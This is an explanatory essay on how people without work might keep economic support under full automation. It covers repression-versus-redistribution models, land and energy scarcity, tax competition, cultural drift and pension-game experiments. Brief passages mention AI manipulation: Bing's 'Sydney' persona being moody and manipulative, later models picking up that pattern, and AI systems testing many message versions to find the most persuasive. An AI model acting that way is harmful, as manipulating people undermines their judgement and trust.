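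Each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the danger that a falling labour share creates for all owners, so firms automate more than owners as a group would like. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a "capitalist state" that acts for the whole group and has three tools.

It can limit automation, and if it has no other tool, it chooses the level that maximizes total wages. It does this even though it doesn't care about workers, because any extra profit would make revolt more tempting, which would cancel the gain to owners. The Roman emperor Vespasian is supposed to have rewarded an engineer for a cheap way of moving columns but refused to use it, because he had to feed his "poor commons".

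It can also redistribute by taxing income to pay for public goods that workers lose if they revolt. As labour's share falls towards zero, the best tax rate for owners rises towards 50%.

The owners can instead use repression, which takes a fixed fraction of output, R, and keeps the chance of a successful revolt at a low level, χ, no matter how many tasks they automate.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that growing wealth favours repression over redistribution. More capital leads to more automation, so owners must redistribute more to prevent revolt, while repression takes the same share of output as before. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive, owners eventually choose repression, though they may redistribute for some time first. If capital keeps accumulating, machines eventually do every task. Letting firms invent new tasks for people doesn't change the point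 at which owners switch to repression.

In this model, a stronger threat of revolt makes repression more likely. In the model from 2000, the same threat led the elite, which had no cheap and reliable way to put down a revolt, to give people the vote.

### What drives the result

One of the paper's examples helps explain the pessimism. Workers value public goods at four times their cost, β is 3.25, repression costs 65% of output and a repressive regime still has a 5% chance of falling. At full automation, redistribution costs owners half their income and leaves a 38% chance that they lose everything, so they keep about 31% of output on average. Repression leaves them with 35% of output and a 95% chance of keeping it, or about 33% on average. Owners therefore choose repression by a narrow margin, even though it uses up almost two-thirds of output.

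Owners choose repression largely because redistribution makes them only slightly safer. The model assumes that redistribution can never end the danger completely. If a 20% tax did leave nobody wanting to revolt, owners would be certain to keep 80% of output, and repression would leave them better off only if it cost less than about 16%. The model can't be used to determine whether a decent income would satisfy most people, but very few pensioners in rich countries today want a revolution.

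Other assumptions also matter. In the model, owners consider only the present, so they can't build a reputation for keeping promises and don't worry that repression might one day be turned on them. Workers own no capital, although a worker with shares in a robot company would lose them in a revolution. The state has no reason to combine money with force, but Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Brazil used both in response to land protests in the 1990s.

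An extension of the model deals with democracy. Voters set taxes as high as they can, and owners can overthrow them at the same cost as repression. Once the economy is rich enough, owners attempt a coup if the tax rate is above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R).

With R at 30% and χ at 5%, the limit is 33.5%. Voters in the model exceed it because they always choose the highest rate they can collect. Real voters who saw a coup coming could stop at 33%, and a third of the output of a fully automated economy might support everyone very well. The model may therefore be a better guide to how much a democracy can safely take from owners than to whether it survives. Even so, the owners' next-best option would limit how much people had to live on.

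### Losses too slow to provoke revolt

Automation might also take people's incomes so gradually that they never rebel. In *Crisis without Collapse*, Ova (2026) tries to explain why markets have survived at least fifteen announcements of capitalism's end since 1848. Part of the theory is that people judge their lives against what they are used to, so after a sudden fall in living standards they feel they have less to lose from taking a risk. As they get used to being poorer, this feeling fades and revolt becomes less likely.

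In Ova's model, the dangerous period lasts

h × log₂(Δ/ε)

years, where Δ is the size of the fall, ε is the smallest fall that would make revolt worthwhile and h is the time people take to get halfway used to a change. Research on life satisfaction suggests an h of about 1.4 to 3.1 years. If the fall is eight times the minimum, people have roughly four to nine years in which to extract concessions. They also have to make those concessions permanent before the period ends, and Ova calls the welfare state "a commitment technology" for this reason.

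In the same model, people feel a gradual loss much less than a sudden one. Suppose they close 30% of the gap between their expectations and their actual income each year. If their income drops by 30 points overnight, they feel a loss of 30 points. If it drops by one point a year for 30 years, the gap never exceeds about 3.3 points, even though they end up just as poor. A population could therefore lose most of its income without ever reaching the point of revolt.

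This would be a serious problem for people who rely on the threat of revolt, but there is little evidence for it. Ova concedes that people's willingness to rebel may not adjust to poverty at the same speed as the happiness they report in surveys. The revolutions that fit the timing (1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989) are famous successes, and nobody has counted the dangerous periods that passed without one.

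Ova also assumes that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolt requires, which is hard to reconcile with figures in the same paper. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In 2019, taxes and benefits lowered it from 0.505 to 0.395 in the United States and from 0.512 to 0.273 in Finland. Greater fear of revolution among Finland's rich seems unlikely to explain this difference. Elections, parties and beliefs about fairness must explain a good part of it, and these might outlast the threat of revolt.

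### Do owners need customers?

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines the common argument that companies will have to support the jobless because somebody has to buy their products. In its model, owners control policy. People buy necessities first and fancier goods as they get richer. Each good has an "oligarch" who owns the best way of making it. Mass production needs skilled staff until AI replaces them, and then the middle class that bought the fancier goods disappears.

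Owners' interests differ in a numerical example where everyone earns 100 from unskilled work and every good sells for 10 and costs its oligarch 5 to make. Without redistribution, people can afford ten goods. The makers of those ten want no taxes, since everyone buys from them anyway. The maker of the twelfth good sells nothing, so he would welcome a one-third tax on profits, which would fund a basic income of 20 and let people buy twelve goods. If the government can't collect more than 25%, he would prefer to block AI and keep the skilled jobs.

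The outcome depends on how owners share power among themselves. If one of them decides alone, he sets the basic income just high enough for people to afford what he sells. If all of them can lobby with money, those who make necessities outbid the rest and redistribution falls to zero. In the example, total profits after tax are 50 with no redistribution and 40 with the one-third tax, so the owners who oppose the tax have more to spend on lobbying. Makers of necessities may also block AI if they expect it to bring high taxes. Saint-Paul adds that if owners also value staying in business for its own sake, those who face ruin will pay more to stop AI and may succeed.

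The example gives everyone 100 from unskilled work, and the owners' motive to support customers depends on this income. If people earn nothing, the equations imply no mass market at any tax rate below 100%. Customers could spend only what owners had given them, so the owners as a group would get back no more than they had paid out. An owner who wants more robots or more land would do better to use his machines to make those. The need for customers could therefore protect people whose wages have fallen, but it offers much less protection to people who have no wages.

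### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is the most widely read version of the bargaining argument. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some governments with oil money to neglect their citizens. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. **AI comes to do almost all paid work more cheaply than people.** The words "almost all" are important. If machines did 95% of the work but couldn't run without the people doing the rest, those people could still strike.
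2. **Governments and companies then get their income from machines and no longer from people.** That depends on who owns the machines. If most households held shares in them, much of the income would reach people before any government or company could withhold it.
3. **The powerful invest in people mainly because it pays.** This is plausible for technical schools and railways. It is much less plausible for nursing homes, or for the lifelong care of people with severe disabilities, which rich countries also fund.
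4. **When it stops paying, they invest less.** Governments with oil money differ a lot in how they treat their citizens, so this isn't inevitable.
5. **People who are no longer needed can't make them continue.** Losing economic leverage doesn't by itself cancel anyone's vote or close the courts. For this premise to hold, those who control the machines must also be able to ignore or capture the institutions that people still control.

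The first two premises describe a loss of bargaining power, and the third and fourth describe how the powerful would respond to it. Someone could accept all four and still expect a democracy to keep supporting people without work, because nearly all of them would be voters with an interest in continuing that support. Drago and Laine want to spread control over AI widely so that people keep some leverage. Their proposal makes most sense to someone who doubts that people can keep the power of their votes for long without any other leverage.

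### Armies that need few people

Force would back votes as a last resort, and until now force has required people. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. They attribute the rise of mass armies to the railway, which could carry and supply huge numbers of men. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made large armies less useful, and armies shrank.

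Many historians think mass armies helped ordinary people win political rights, since a state that asks millions of men to risk their lives has reason to offer them something in return. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women. But conscription didn't guarantee rights. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history and gave its soldiers no real say in government.

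The end of mass armies is a more useful test. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and most of western Europe ended or suspended conscription after the Cold War. None of these countries took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. This is evidence that rights can outlast one of the reasons for granting them, but it is incomplete because the same men were still working and paying taxes.

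Governments also depend on soldiers to keep control at home. In February 1917, much of the garrison in Petrograd mutinied after officers ordered troops to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. Every government that relies on human soldiers and police has to consider whether they will obey, since they have relatives among the people they might be ordered to shoot. A government with armed machines would have much less reason to worry about disobedience.

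Under the formula for coups, owners put up with taxes of up to about 67% when repression costs 65% of output. If surveillance and armed machines cut that cost to 10%, the limit falls to 14.5%. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI could make repression cheaper, although their main results don't rely on it. The cost could fall within a few years, whereas people might take decades to lose their place in the economy. A population could therefore lose its protection against force while most of its members still had jobs.

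### What can protect people without leverage

All of these models may exaggerate how easily the powerful can take back what they have conceded. A coup has the same coordination problem as a revolt. Each general, judge and tax official must decide whether to join without knowing who else will, and those who join a failed coup may go to prison. Someone with a secure salary has good reason to wait, just as a well-paid worker has good reason not to join a revolt. Democratic institutions make it harder for plotters to coordinate, because they spread the necessary powers among many people and give officials a clear rule about whose orders to follow. Automation would weaken this protection if machines replaced the officials and soldiers too, so people have a strong reason to keep humans in those jobs even after machines could do them better.

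Groups have also gained protection with little or no power to make threats. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, although cattle can't strike, vote or rebel. Nineteenth-century parliaments limited children's working hours in factories, although children had little more power. In both cases people with influence acted on the group's behalf, out of sympathy or principle. But sympathy has done far more to stop cruelty that served little purpose than to stop people from using cattle for profit. Two centuries after the 1822 law, people still kill cattle in enormous numbers because beef is popular and profitable.

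Owners are also divided among themselves. *Automation and Repression* assumes a capitalist state only for convenience, and Saint-Paul's oligarchs disagree about almost everything. Such divisions can help people at the bottom. In 1867, British Conservatives competing with the Liberals passed a reform that roughly doubled the electorate, though historians still debate whether party rivalry or the previous year's riots contributed more. Rival owners of machines might court people without work in the same way, but they would have little reason to unless those people's votes still helped decide who governed.

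## Models of competition, scarce resources and cultural change

Owners who have nothing to fear from people without work might still support them if it cost very little, and fast growth could reduce the cost as a share of output. Suppose support takes 20% of output today and its real cost stays fixed. After 30 years of 10% annual growth, output would be about 17 times as large, and support would take about 1.1% of it. With 3% annual growth, support would take about 8%.

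The claim that supporting everyone would become trivial relies on this arithmetic, which assumes that recipients' living standards stay the same while the economy grows seventeenfold. If benefits rose in line with output, support would still take 20% of it. The arithmetic also assumes that everything recipients buy becomes cheaper relative to output, which is plausible for medicine and entertainment but much less so for land and energy.

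### What support costs if some goods stay scarce

Let s be the share of output that support takes at the start, a the part of recipients' spending that goes on scarce goods, g the growth rate of output, and π the yearly rise in the price of scarce goods relative to other goods. After n years, support takes

s × [(1 − a) + a(1 + π)ⁿ] / (1 + g)ⁿ

of output. If land and energy make up 40% of the basket and their price rises in step with output, that part of the basket keeps taking 8% of output however rich the economy becomes. The rest shrinks to 0.7%, so the total in the 10% case is about 8.7%.

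The 20% pays only for people who need support now, and automation would also add recipients. The table shows the share of output that support takes after 30 years, including a case in which three times as many people need it.

| | 3% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the basket stays scarce | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| 40% of the basket rises in price with output | 12.9% | 8.7% |
| The same, with three times as many recipients | 38.8% | 26.1% |

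The price of land and energy could also rise faster than output. If it rose by 12% a year while output grew by 10%, the share of output needed to support the original group would fall at first, but it would return to 20% after about 51 years and keep rising.

### Why machines might price people out

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that before industrialisation, land was scarce but labour was plentiful. Population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive on. Industry then made labour the scarce factor, and wages rose as output increased twentyfold.

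Machines that can do people's work could reverse this. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, point out that if owners can build more machine workers whenever it is profitable, labour stops limiting output. Output is then limited by whatever nobody can make more of, such as land, and the owners of those scarce resources collect the gains. Rent per hectare equals land's share of output times total output, divided by the number of hectares. If land's share stays constant, rent rises in proportion to output, as in the table. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, its share grows and rent rises faster than output.

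Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to benefit at first, because the early machines would mostly need things like silicon that people don't want much of. Later, growing numbers of machines would bid against people for land and energy. The human population could then fall without starvation if many couples decided they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

A fixed income gives little protection if the prices of necessities keep rising. Suppose someone receives 100 a year and spends 40 of it on rent and energy. If those prices rise by 10% a year, the same home and energy will cost about 104 after ten years, more than the person's whole income. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) compares this danger to recent famines, in which biofuel production competed with people for food crops. The world could become much richer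 while people with small incomes lost access to necessities.

But land doesn't have to become more expensive. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who buy machine-made goods, land and everything else, and finds that land rents rise only if total spending on machine-made goods falls. If software becomes ten times cheaper and people use five times as much of it, they spend half as much on software and have more left to bid for land, so rents rise. If they use twenty times as much, they spend twice as much on software and land rents fall. The result is provisional, because Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and hasn't finished checking the proofs by hand. The model also assumes that machines don't use land, so it leaves out what worries Korinek and Stiglitz.

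Energy may be less of a constraint than land. People use only a tiny fraction of the solar energy that reaches Earth, and Korinek and Stiglitz allow that capable AI might remove one resource limit after another. Machines also don't need to be located where people live, so a data centre in a desert raises electricity prices without raising rents in Lyon.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest several protections. People already own much of the world's land, and if the law stopped them from selling it to machines, rising prices couldn't force them off it and the land would become a kind of human "reservation". Owners would be tempted to sell, because machines could earn more from the land and so could outbid other people. Because energy is used up when it is consumed, people would need permanent rights to a yearly supply. A government could instead pay an income that rises with the price of land and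 energy.

A government could fund that income by taxing land rents. Such a tax needn't reduce output, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that, with this tax, automation could leave everyone better off. A rising land tax could force people off their plots if machines kept the proceeds, but could help people stay if they received the proceeds themselves. All these remedies depend on machines, or whoever controls them, obeying the law.

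### Tax competition between states

Even if a society can afford to support its people, its government may not be able to collect the money if owners can move their machines or profits abroad. Suppose all output goes to the owners of machines and the government taxes it at rate t. Let ε measure how strongly owners respond, so that if they keep 1% less of their income, roughly ε% of the machines leave. Revenue is then proportional to

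t(1 − t)^ε,

which is highest when t = 1/(1 + ε). At ε = 1 the best rate is 50%, and it raises 25% of what the economy would have produced without the tax. At ε = 4 the best rate is 20%, which raises only about 8.2%.

These limits matter only if support is expensive. A government facing ε = 4 would fall just short of paying for support that cost 8.7% of output, and one facing ε = 1 couldn't pay the 26.1% in the last row of the table. But even at ε = 30, a government could pay for support that cost 1.1%. So tax competition makes support unaffordable only if owners can leave cheaply, other states offer them lower taxes, and support costs more than a government can raise from things that can't leave.

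Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and the same scarcity that makes support expensive increases what a land tax can raise. If rents on land and natural energy sources came to 15% of output, a 60% tax on them would raise 9% of output, enough to cover support in the 8.7% case. Owners might still have enough power to stop a government from imposing such a tax.

### A simulation of a country that imports its AI

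*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) explores these problems in a computer model with 2,000 households. Robots work inside the country and earn an ordinary return. AI earns an extra profit for whoever owns the underlying models, because they are hard to copy. In the main case, a country like Britain buys its AI from a foreign company, which charges local businesses a licence fee.

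Without a special tax, about 13% of output leaves the country each year as licence fees. Corporate tax collects little of this money because businesses deduct the fees as a cost. A 15% tax on robots raises 1.5% of output but does not apply to the fees either. A 10% levy on AI revenue earned in the country does apply to them and raises 3.7% of output. That would be more than enough to fund support costing 1.1% of output, but less than half of what is needed if support costs 8.7%.

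The foreign company can also use its profits to buy capital in the country. With no tax, it ends up owning about 69% of the capital stock. The levy reduces this to 51%, and a 30% tax on the fees as they leave the country, with the revenue paid out to residents, reduces it to 40%. These figures assume that the company reinvests all its profits locally. If it takes them home as goods, it ends up owning none of the capital stock, but the country's output is lower.

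Moving the servers abroad doesn't reduce the company's tax, because the levy applies to what it earns from local customers. It can still pay less by reporting the income in a tax haven. When Wossnig assumes this is easier, revenue from the full set of taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output and foreign ownership rises from 34% to 48%. The company may also offer less AI to the country if it keeps less of the profit. When the model includes this response, revenue still grows as the levy rises to 40%, but output falls to about 78% of its level without the levy.

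A government can keep generous promises if its taxes are high enough to fund them. A simulated government that pays a universal income falls into ever-growing debt with a 15% income tax but stays solvent with a 30% tax.

The ranking of the taxes is more useful than the numbers, because Wossnig assumes the size of the AI profits rather than estimating it. Workers keep a substantial share of income throughout, so the model doesn't describe a country where nearly everyone has lost their job. The model also leaves out retaliation by other states. The United States has opposed foreign taxes on its technology companies, and Wossnig notes that Canada repealed its digital tax and India dropped a similar levy. A country could instead promote free, openly available AI models, which would shrink the foreign profits without provoking a trade dispute but would leave the country nothing to tax.

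### Firms and societies that spend less

Competition makes it hardest for firms to support the workers they have replaced when profit margins are thin. Suppose two companies each make chairs for 96 and sell them for 100. If one also spends 5 per chair on pensions for replaced workers, it loses 1 on every chair, and its rival takes over the market. A company with a patent and a margin of 40 could keep paying. The chair makers could also keep paying if the law required both to do so, since each could raise its price without losing customers to the other. Competitive pressure therefore matters most for voluntary support and for legal duties that some competitors can escape.

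Kulveit and colleagues fear that companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains people need if machines did most of the buying. But if the whole market grows, people can still be a large market even as their share of spending shrinks. Their incomes and the price of scarce inputs matter more than that share. For example, a bakery might close if its customers had less to spend, or if a new data centre next door drove up its rent and electricity bill, but the data centre's opening alone wouldn't close it.

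Over longer periods, societies that support many people might shrink relative to societies that don't. If two societies start with equal output, and one grows by 8% a year because it spends heavily on support while the other grows by 10%, the first will have about 37% of their combined output after 30 years and about 14% after a century. If support slows its growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, it will still have about 48% after a century.

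A society can also lose ground to a faster-growing neighbour and keep supporting its people. Uruguay's economy has long been a small fraction of Brazil's, and Uruguay still pays pensions. For this kind of selection to end that support, the faster-growing society would have to conquer the other, take the resources it lives on, or persuade it to change. That is more likely if machines make conquest easy and their owners are short of land.

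### A single state or a binding agreement

A single dominant state could tax machines heavily and support everyone indefinitely without driving capital abroad or being outgrown by a stingier rival. But if it stopped, people would have nowhere else to go, and no foreign government could object effectively. Their safety would then depend on that state's politics and values, and on whether it could commit itself to keep paying.

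A binding agreement between states could remove the rivalry while still leaving people other countries to move to. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, but in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from its main provisions. Every country has an incentive to ask for such an exception. A country that hosts 1% of the world's machines could attract many more by charging half the agreed tax, and would gain even if worldwide tax revenue fell.

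A tax agreement could work without every tax haven joining if countries with large markets made foreign companies pay the agreed tax before selling to their residents. Companies would then save nothing by moving to a haven. This would work only while people's purchases mattered to the companies, and they would not matter if machines mainly traded with each other.

### How owners could lose their share

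The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people who lived off what they own, rather than depending on a government, would still see their share of wealth shrink, even without theft or taxes. A fast-changing economy creates new kinds of capital, and investors who own the old kinds can't buy into all of the new ones. The founders and managers of new businesses also know more than their investors and keep some of the gains. If AI systems can act for themselves and own things, they also get some of those gains and can reinvest them.

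If existing owners lose 1% of their share of the total at each round of reinvestment, they have 0.99ⁿ of their original share after n rounds, and half of it after 69. If they lose 10% each round, their share halves in about seven rounds. Millidge thinks the actual loss is far larger than 1% and that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. He compares people in an automated economy to the landed aristocracies that lost their dominance during industrialisation.

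He also thinks living standards may rise a lot while this happens. If the economy grows by 5% and owners lose 1% of their share each round, their wealth still grows by about 4% per round. After 69 rounds their share has halved, but they are about 14 times as rich. Their wealth shrinks only if they lose more than about 4.8% of their share per round.

But how much they can buy of anything whose price rises in step with output depends on their share. People who are 14 times richer can buy 14 times as many goods that haven't risen in price, but only about half as much land if land has become 29 times as expensive. Dilution is therefore mostly harmless if goods are plentiful, but much more serious if Korinek and Stiglitz are right about scarcity.

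The argument also depends on who the newcomers are. If machines can't legally own anything, new fortunes go to other people, as they do today, and humanity as a whole loses nothing. Existing owners may also recover part of their losses by investing in the newcomers. If they lost 1% of their share each round but gained 1% of the newcomers' share, they would drift towards owning half of everything rather than nothing.

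### Norms that no longer need people

Wealth and tax revenue do not help people without work if those in charge stop wanting to support them. Until now, even a vicious ideology has needed enough living believers to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues fear that harmful norms could do more damage once they no longer depend on people to hold and spread them.

AI systems that write, recommend and discuss much of what people read could keep such an ideology going without human believers. They could also test thousands of versions of a message and find the most persuasive one before people learn to resist it.

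Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of machines passing on a cultural pattern. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, companies trained later models on those posts, and some of those models could easily slip into the same behavior. Little harm came of it. The later models learned the pattern from text, but its spread depended on people finding Sydney interesting and sharing it.

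Harmful norms used to tend to die out if they ruined the communities that held them, but this protected communities better than it protected their weakest members. A community that starved its farmers would soon collapse, while one that neglected its frail elderly might not, and could even have had more food for its soldiers. Slavery lasted for centuries in societies whose free members prospered. So when old people were treated well, affection, religion or law probably protected them more than competition between cultures did. Automation wouldn't necessarily remove any of these, but it would remove the protection that competition gave able-bodied workers, who would then rely on the same things as the elderly.

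People could also keep a rich culture and still lose influence over the norms that matter. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who have little influence over the states they live in. A population on benefits might firmly believe that society owes it a living, but its security depends on whether those who control the money agree.

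### Would keeping people look decadent?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who worked with Kulveit and colleagues on their paper, has suggested that values could shift to people's disadvantage, so that keeping humans alive in comfort looks decadent if the same resources could run many digital minds. Suppose one person's food, home and travel need 5,000 watts, and a digital mind that enjoys its life needs 50. Anyone who counts all happy lives equally might then ask why one person should use power that could run a hundred digital minds.

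For the argument to hold, digital minds would have to have experiences that matter, or at least convince people that they do. Those in power would have to care about total wellbeing, not just the wellbeing of people who already exist. And resources such as energy would have to be scarce enough that supporting people meant running fewer digital minds.

People rarely reason this way now. A family may spend $100,000 a year on a grandmother's nursing home, although the same money could save many children's lives in poor countries, because they love her and have never met the children. Hardly anyone calls this decadent. Digital minds might get more sympathy from people if they were friends and colleagues rather than distant strangers. If AI systems came to make these decisions themselves, they would not have such family ties.

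### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson argues that cultures stay healthy when there are many of them and the ones that make bad mistakes lose out to others. A few centuries ago the world had many small, poor cultures, and those that made mistakes suffered severely from war, famine and disease. Trade and mass media have since merged most of them into a few enormous cultures, which are rich and peaceful enough to survive bad choices. Their shared values now change quickly, and little pushes them back towards what works. Hanson calls this cultural drift and gives as an example the fall in birth rates below replacement level in most rich countries.

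Low birth rates have other possible causes, including contraception and the cost of housing, so they are weak evidence for the theory as a whole. Drift also has no fixed direction. Over the same centuries, countries abolished slavery and introduced state pensions and legal rights for disabled people. If Hanson is right, we can't assume that people's current willingness to support others will last 50 years, but the theory gives no particular reason to expect it to fall.

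The risks from cultural drift and competition also partly offset each other. Fierce rivalry between societies would put those with strange new values at a disadvantage, but also those that spend heavily on generosity. If rivalry is weak, a society can stay generous for a very long time, but its values could also drift away from generosity. A single world state would be the extreme case, because no competitor could force it to stop supporting people or replace it if its values changed for the worse.

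### A norm that weakens as fewer people work

Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, built a formal model of one norm that matters a great deal here, the belief that people should live off their own work. In their model, people feel less ashamed of living on benefits when more people around them do the same. A person takes a job if

u((1 − t)w) > u(T) + m − v(x).

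Here w is the wage, t the tax rate, T the benefit and m the value of free time. The function u measures the satisfaction people get from money, and v(x) is the shame of living on benefits when a share x of the population does so. As x rises, v falls, and people need a higher wage to make work worthwhile.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the benefit is 50, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, m is 0.7, and shame is 0.6 times the share of people who still work. If 10% of people live on benefits, the others will accept any job that pays more than about 59 after tax. If half do, the job must pay more than about 75. Provided that the government can fund it in both cases, the same benefit can therefore lead to a society where few people claim and the norm stays strong, or to one where many claim because many others already do.

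People in the model also vote on taxes and benefits. They may end up with low taxes, supported by a majority who work, or high taxes, supported by a majority who receive benefits. If automation put most people on benefits, they would easily have the votes for generous payments. But wages are the only source of tax revenue in the model, so the government could pay them little unless it could also tax machines.

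The norm against claiming benefits both protects and harms people who can't work. As long as workers pay for benefits, it keeps the number of claimants low enough for the government to support those who have no choice. But shame in this model depends only on how many people claim, not on why they claim, so a paralysed man feels as much shame as a man who chooses not to work. People who can't work are better off where others distinguish between them and people who choose not to.

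Once machines produce nearly everything, the norm that everyone should live off their own work no longer helps to pay for benefits. The shame of claiming should also fade, since almost everyone would be doing it. The danger would come from people who still earned money or owned machines and still believed in the norm. The model leaves this out because its voters care only about their own gain, not about whether recipients deserve help. In reality, a small group of payers could keep the norm long after everyone else had given it up, and use it to justify cuts.

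### Cheap generosity and old obligations

There are good reasons to doubt that cultural attitudes would turn against people without work. With abundance, supporting them would take a smaller share of others' income, and people who refuse to give up a fifth of their income may happily give up a hundredth. If machines do the work, those who pay also have less reason to resent others for not doing their share.

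But people may not pay for support even when it costs them little. Since 1970, the UN has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and together they have usually given less than half of that. The money would matter far more to the recipients than to the donors, but the recipients can't vote in the donors' elections. If people without work lost their influence over those who controlled the machines, even support costing 1.1% of output might not be safe.

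Cultural obligations can also last a very long time. Muslims have treated zakat, a yearly payment to the poor and certain other groups, as a religious duty for about fourteen centuries, through many changes of ruler and economy. The usual rate is 2.5% of qualifying wealth, so the payment grows as the giver becomes richer, unlike a fixed cash benefit. A similar duty on the owners of machines could keep pace with even very fast growth, as long as each new generation of owners accepted it.

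## Experiments and surveys on who is thought to deserve support

In the models of pensions, selfish workers support their elders because they can see that they benefit from doing so. When students played the simplest of these models as a game for money, most didn't see the benefit. Students in other experiments were more generous, though apparently not because they feared punishment. The security of people without work may therefore depend a good deal on whom others want to help, and most people have firm views about that.

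### The pension game in the laboratory

*Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) tested Hammond's Pension Game on 77 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The players formed a line, and each chose once whether to give or keep, after seeing all the earlier choices. A gift went to the previous player, as a worker's taxes go to people who have retired. The table shows what a player earned, in Dutch guilders.

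| | Next player gives | Next player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives | 50 | 15 |
| Player keeps | 70 | 30 |

Everyone earns 50 guilders if all players give and 30 if all keep. But giving costs the giver 15 or 20 guilders whatever the next player does, so a selfish player will give only if this makes the next player more likely to give too. After each choice there is a 10% chance that the line ends, so no player can know she is the last.

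The first 39 students played without advice. Only 5 of the 31 who got a turn chose to give. All 39 also wrote down what they would do at every position in the line, for everything that earlier players might have done. Twenty-eight of them would always keep. Only two thought of giving to players who had behaved well and refusing those who hadn't, which is the idea the whole theory depends on.

The other 38 students read an earlier participant's advice to give if everyone before them had given, and otherwise to keep. This time 11 of 30 players gave. Each version had only four lines of players, so the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.06). More than half of the students now wrote strategies that punished players for keeping, but 16 of the 38 would still keep whatever happened.

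Even with the advice, players who gave earned less on average (36 guilders) than players who kept (42.5 guilders). The next player gave 60% of the time after a gift and 29% of the time after a refusal. With these payoffs, the rate of giving after a gift would have had to be about 76% for giving to pay off.

### When punishment backfires

To see how the written strategies would work together, Offerman and colleagues had a computer arrange them in random order a million times. In the group with no advice, about 18% of players gave, wherever they stood in the line. In the group that had learned about punishment, giving began at 37% at the front of the line but quickly fell to 7%. A single player who always keeps makes all the strict punishers behind him keep as well.

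Rangel's rule is meant to prevent this by sparing anyone who refused support for a good reason. Only two of the 77 students thought of anything like it. When the computer used Rangel's rule instead of the strict one, giving rose to 23%, but too many players refused to give regardless for any system of punishment to work well.

Some students were also too kind to carry out their own threats. Five times, a student who had adopted the strict rule on paper gave when the rule required keeping. Offerman and colleagues suspect that these students only realised how harsh the rule was when they had to apply it. In Rangel's model, people who showed this sort of pity would lose their own pensions.

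A state pension doesn't collapse when some workers would rather keep their money, because the law makes them pay. But if owners of machines supported people only by custom, a few who refused could set off the same kind of collapse as in the simulation. The students were strangers making one small decision, though, and owners who dealt with each other for years might sustain the custom better.

### Generosity without a threat

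In an experiment by van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1998), *Transfers and the effect of monitoring in an overlapping-generations experiment*, players gave on average about halfway between what selfish players would give and what would have been best for everyone, according to Güth, Offerman and colleagues (2000) in *An experimental study on the crowding-out effect of public transfers*. In theory, selfish players should have given nothing, because the game had a fixed end.

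Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this. *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995) reports that varying how much players could learn about what earlier generations had given made little difference. Players were fairly generous even when they were experienced, and they showed only weak signs of rewarding generosity or punishing meanness.

This is encouraging because it suggests that many people will support others without being forced to. But the recipients in these games depend on the givers' goodwill, since a player who stopped giving would have had little to fear. We also can't tell from these games how long the generosity would last if giving became more expensive.

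In *Intergenerational Transfers and Private Savings*, Van der Heijden, Nelissen and colleagues (1997) let players in an experiment save for their own old age, and the players gradually stopped supporting each other. Real workers have savings too and still pay for pensions, but they have no choice about the taxes. The owners of an automated economy could easily provide for themselves, and if they also controlled the tax system, they could opt out as the players did.

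A compulsory pension can provide most of the benefit of sharing income between youth and old age, even if everyone is selfish. Güth and colleagues designed a game with two families, in which each player has an income when young and none when old. A player's score is her spending in youth multiplied by her spending in old age, so she does best if the two are equal. Suppose her income is 100 and nobody gives anything voluntarily. With a 5% pension tax, she has 95 when young and 5 when old, and her score is 475. With a 25% tax, she has 75 and 25, and scores 1,875. The best possible score is 2,500, so the higher tax alone gives her three-quarters of it.

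Players could also support their parent or give money to their child, and Güth and colleagues expected the higher tax to reduce both. *Are Family Transfers Crowded Out by Public Transfers?*, the article on the experiment, reports that the higher tax reduced gifts to children but not support for parents. One likely reason is that the pension system shares the benefit of a gift to a child, because the state taxes the child's extra income and half of that tax goes to the pensioner in the other family. The "children" were other students, so the game leaves out the main reason parents spend money on their children. But the result is some evidence against the fear that state pensions make people stop helping their parents.

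### The five criteria

Most decisions about support are not about individuals. Voters and politicians decide how much to spend on pensioners or the unemployed as a group, and they have opinions about each group. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five criteria behind people's judgements of deservingness, that is, of who should get help:

- Control: people seem more deserving if they couldn't have avoided their situation.
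- Need: people in greater need seem to have a stronger claim.
- Reciprocity: it helps to have contributed in the past, or to be likely to contribute later.
- Attitude: people prefer recipients who are grateful and cooperative.
- Identity: people are more willing to help those they see as part of their own group.

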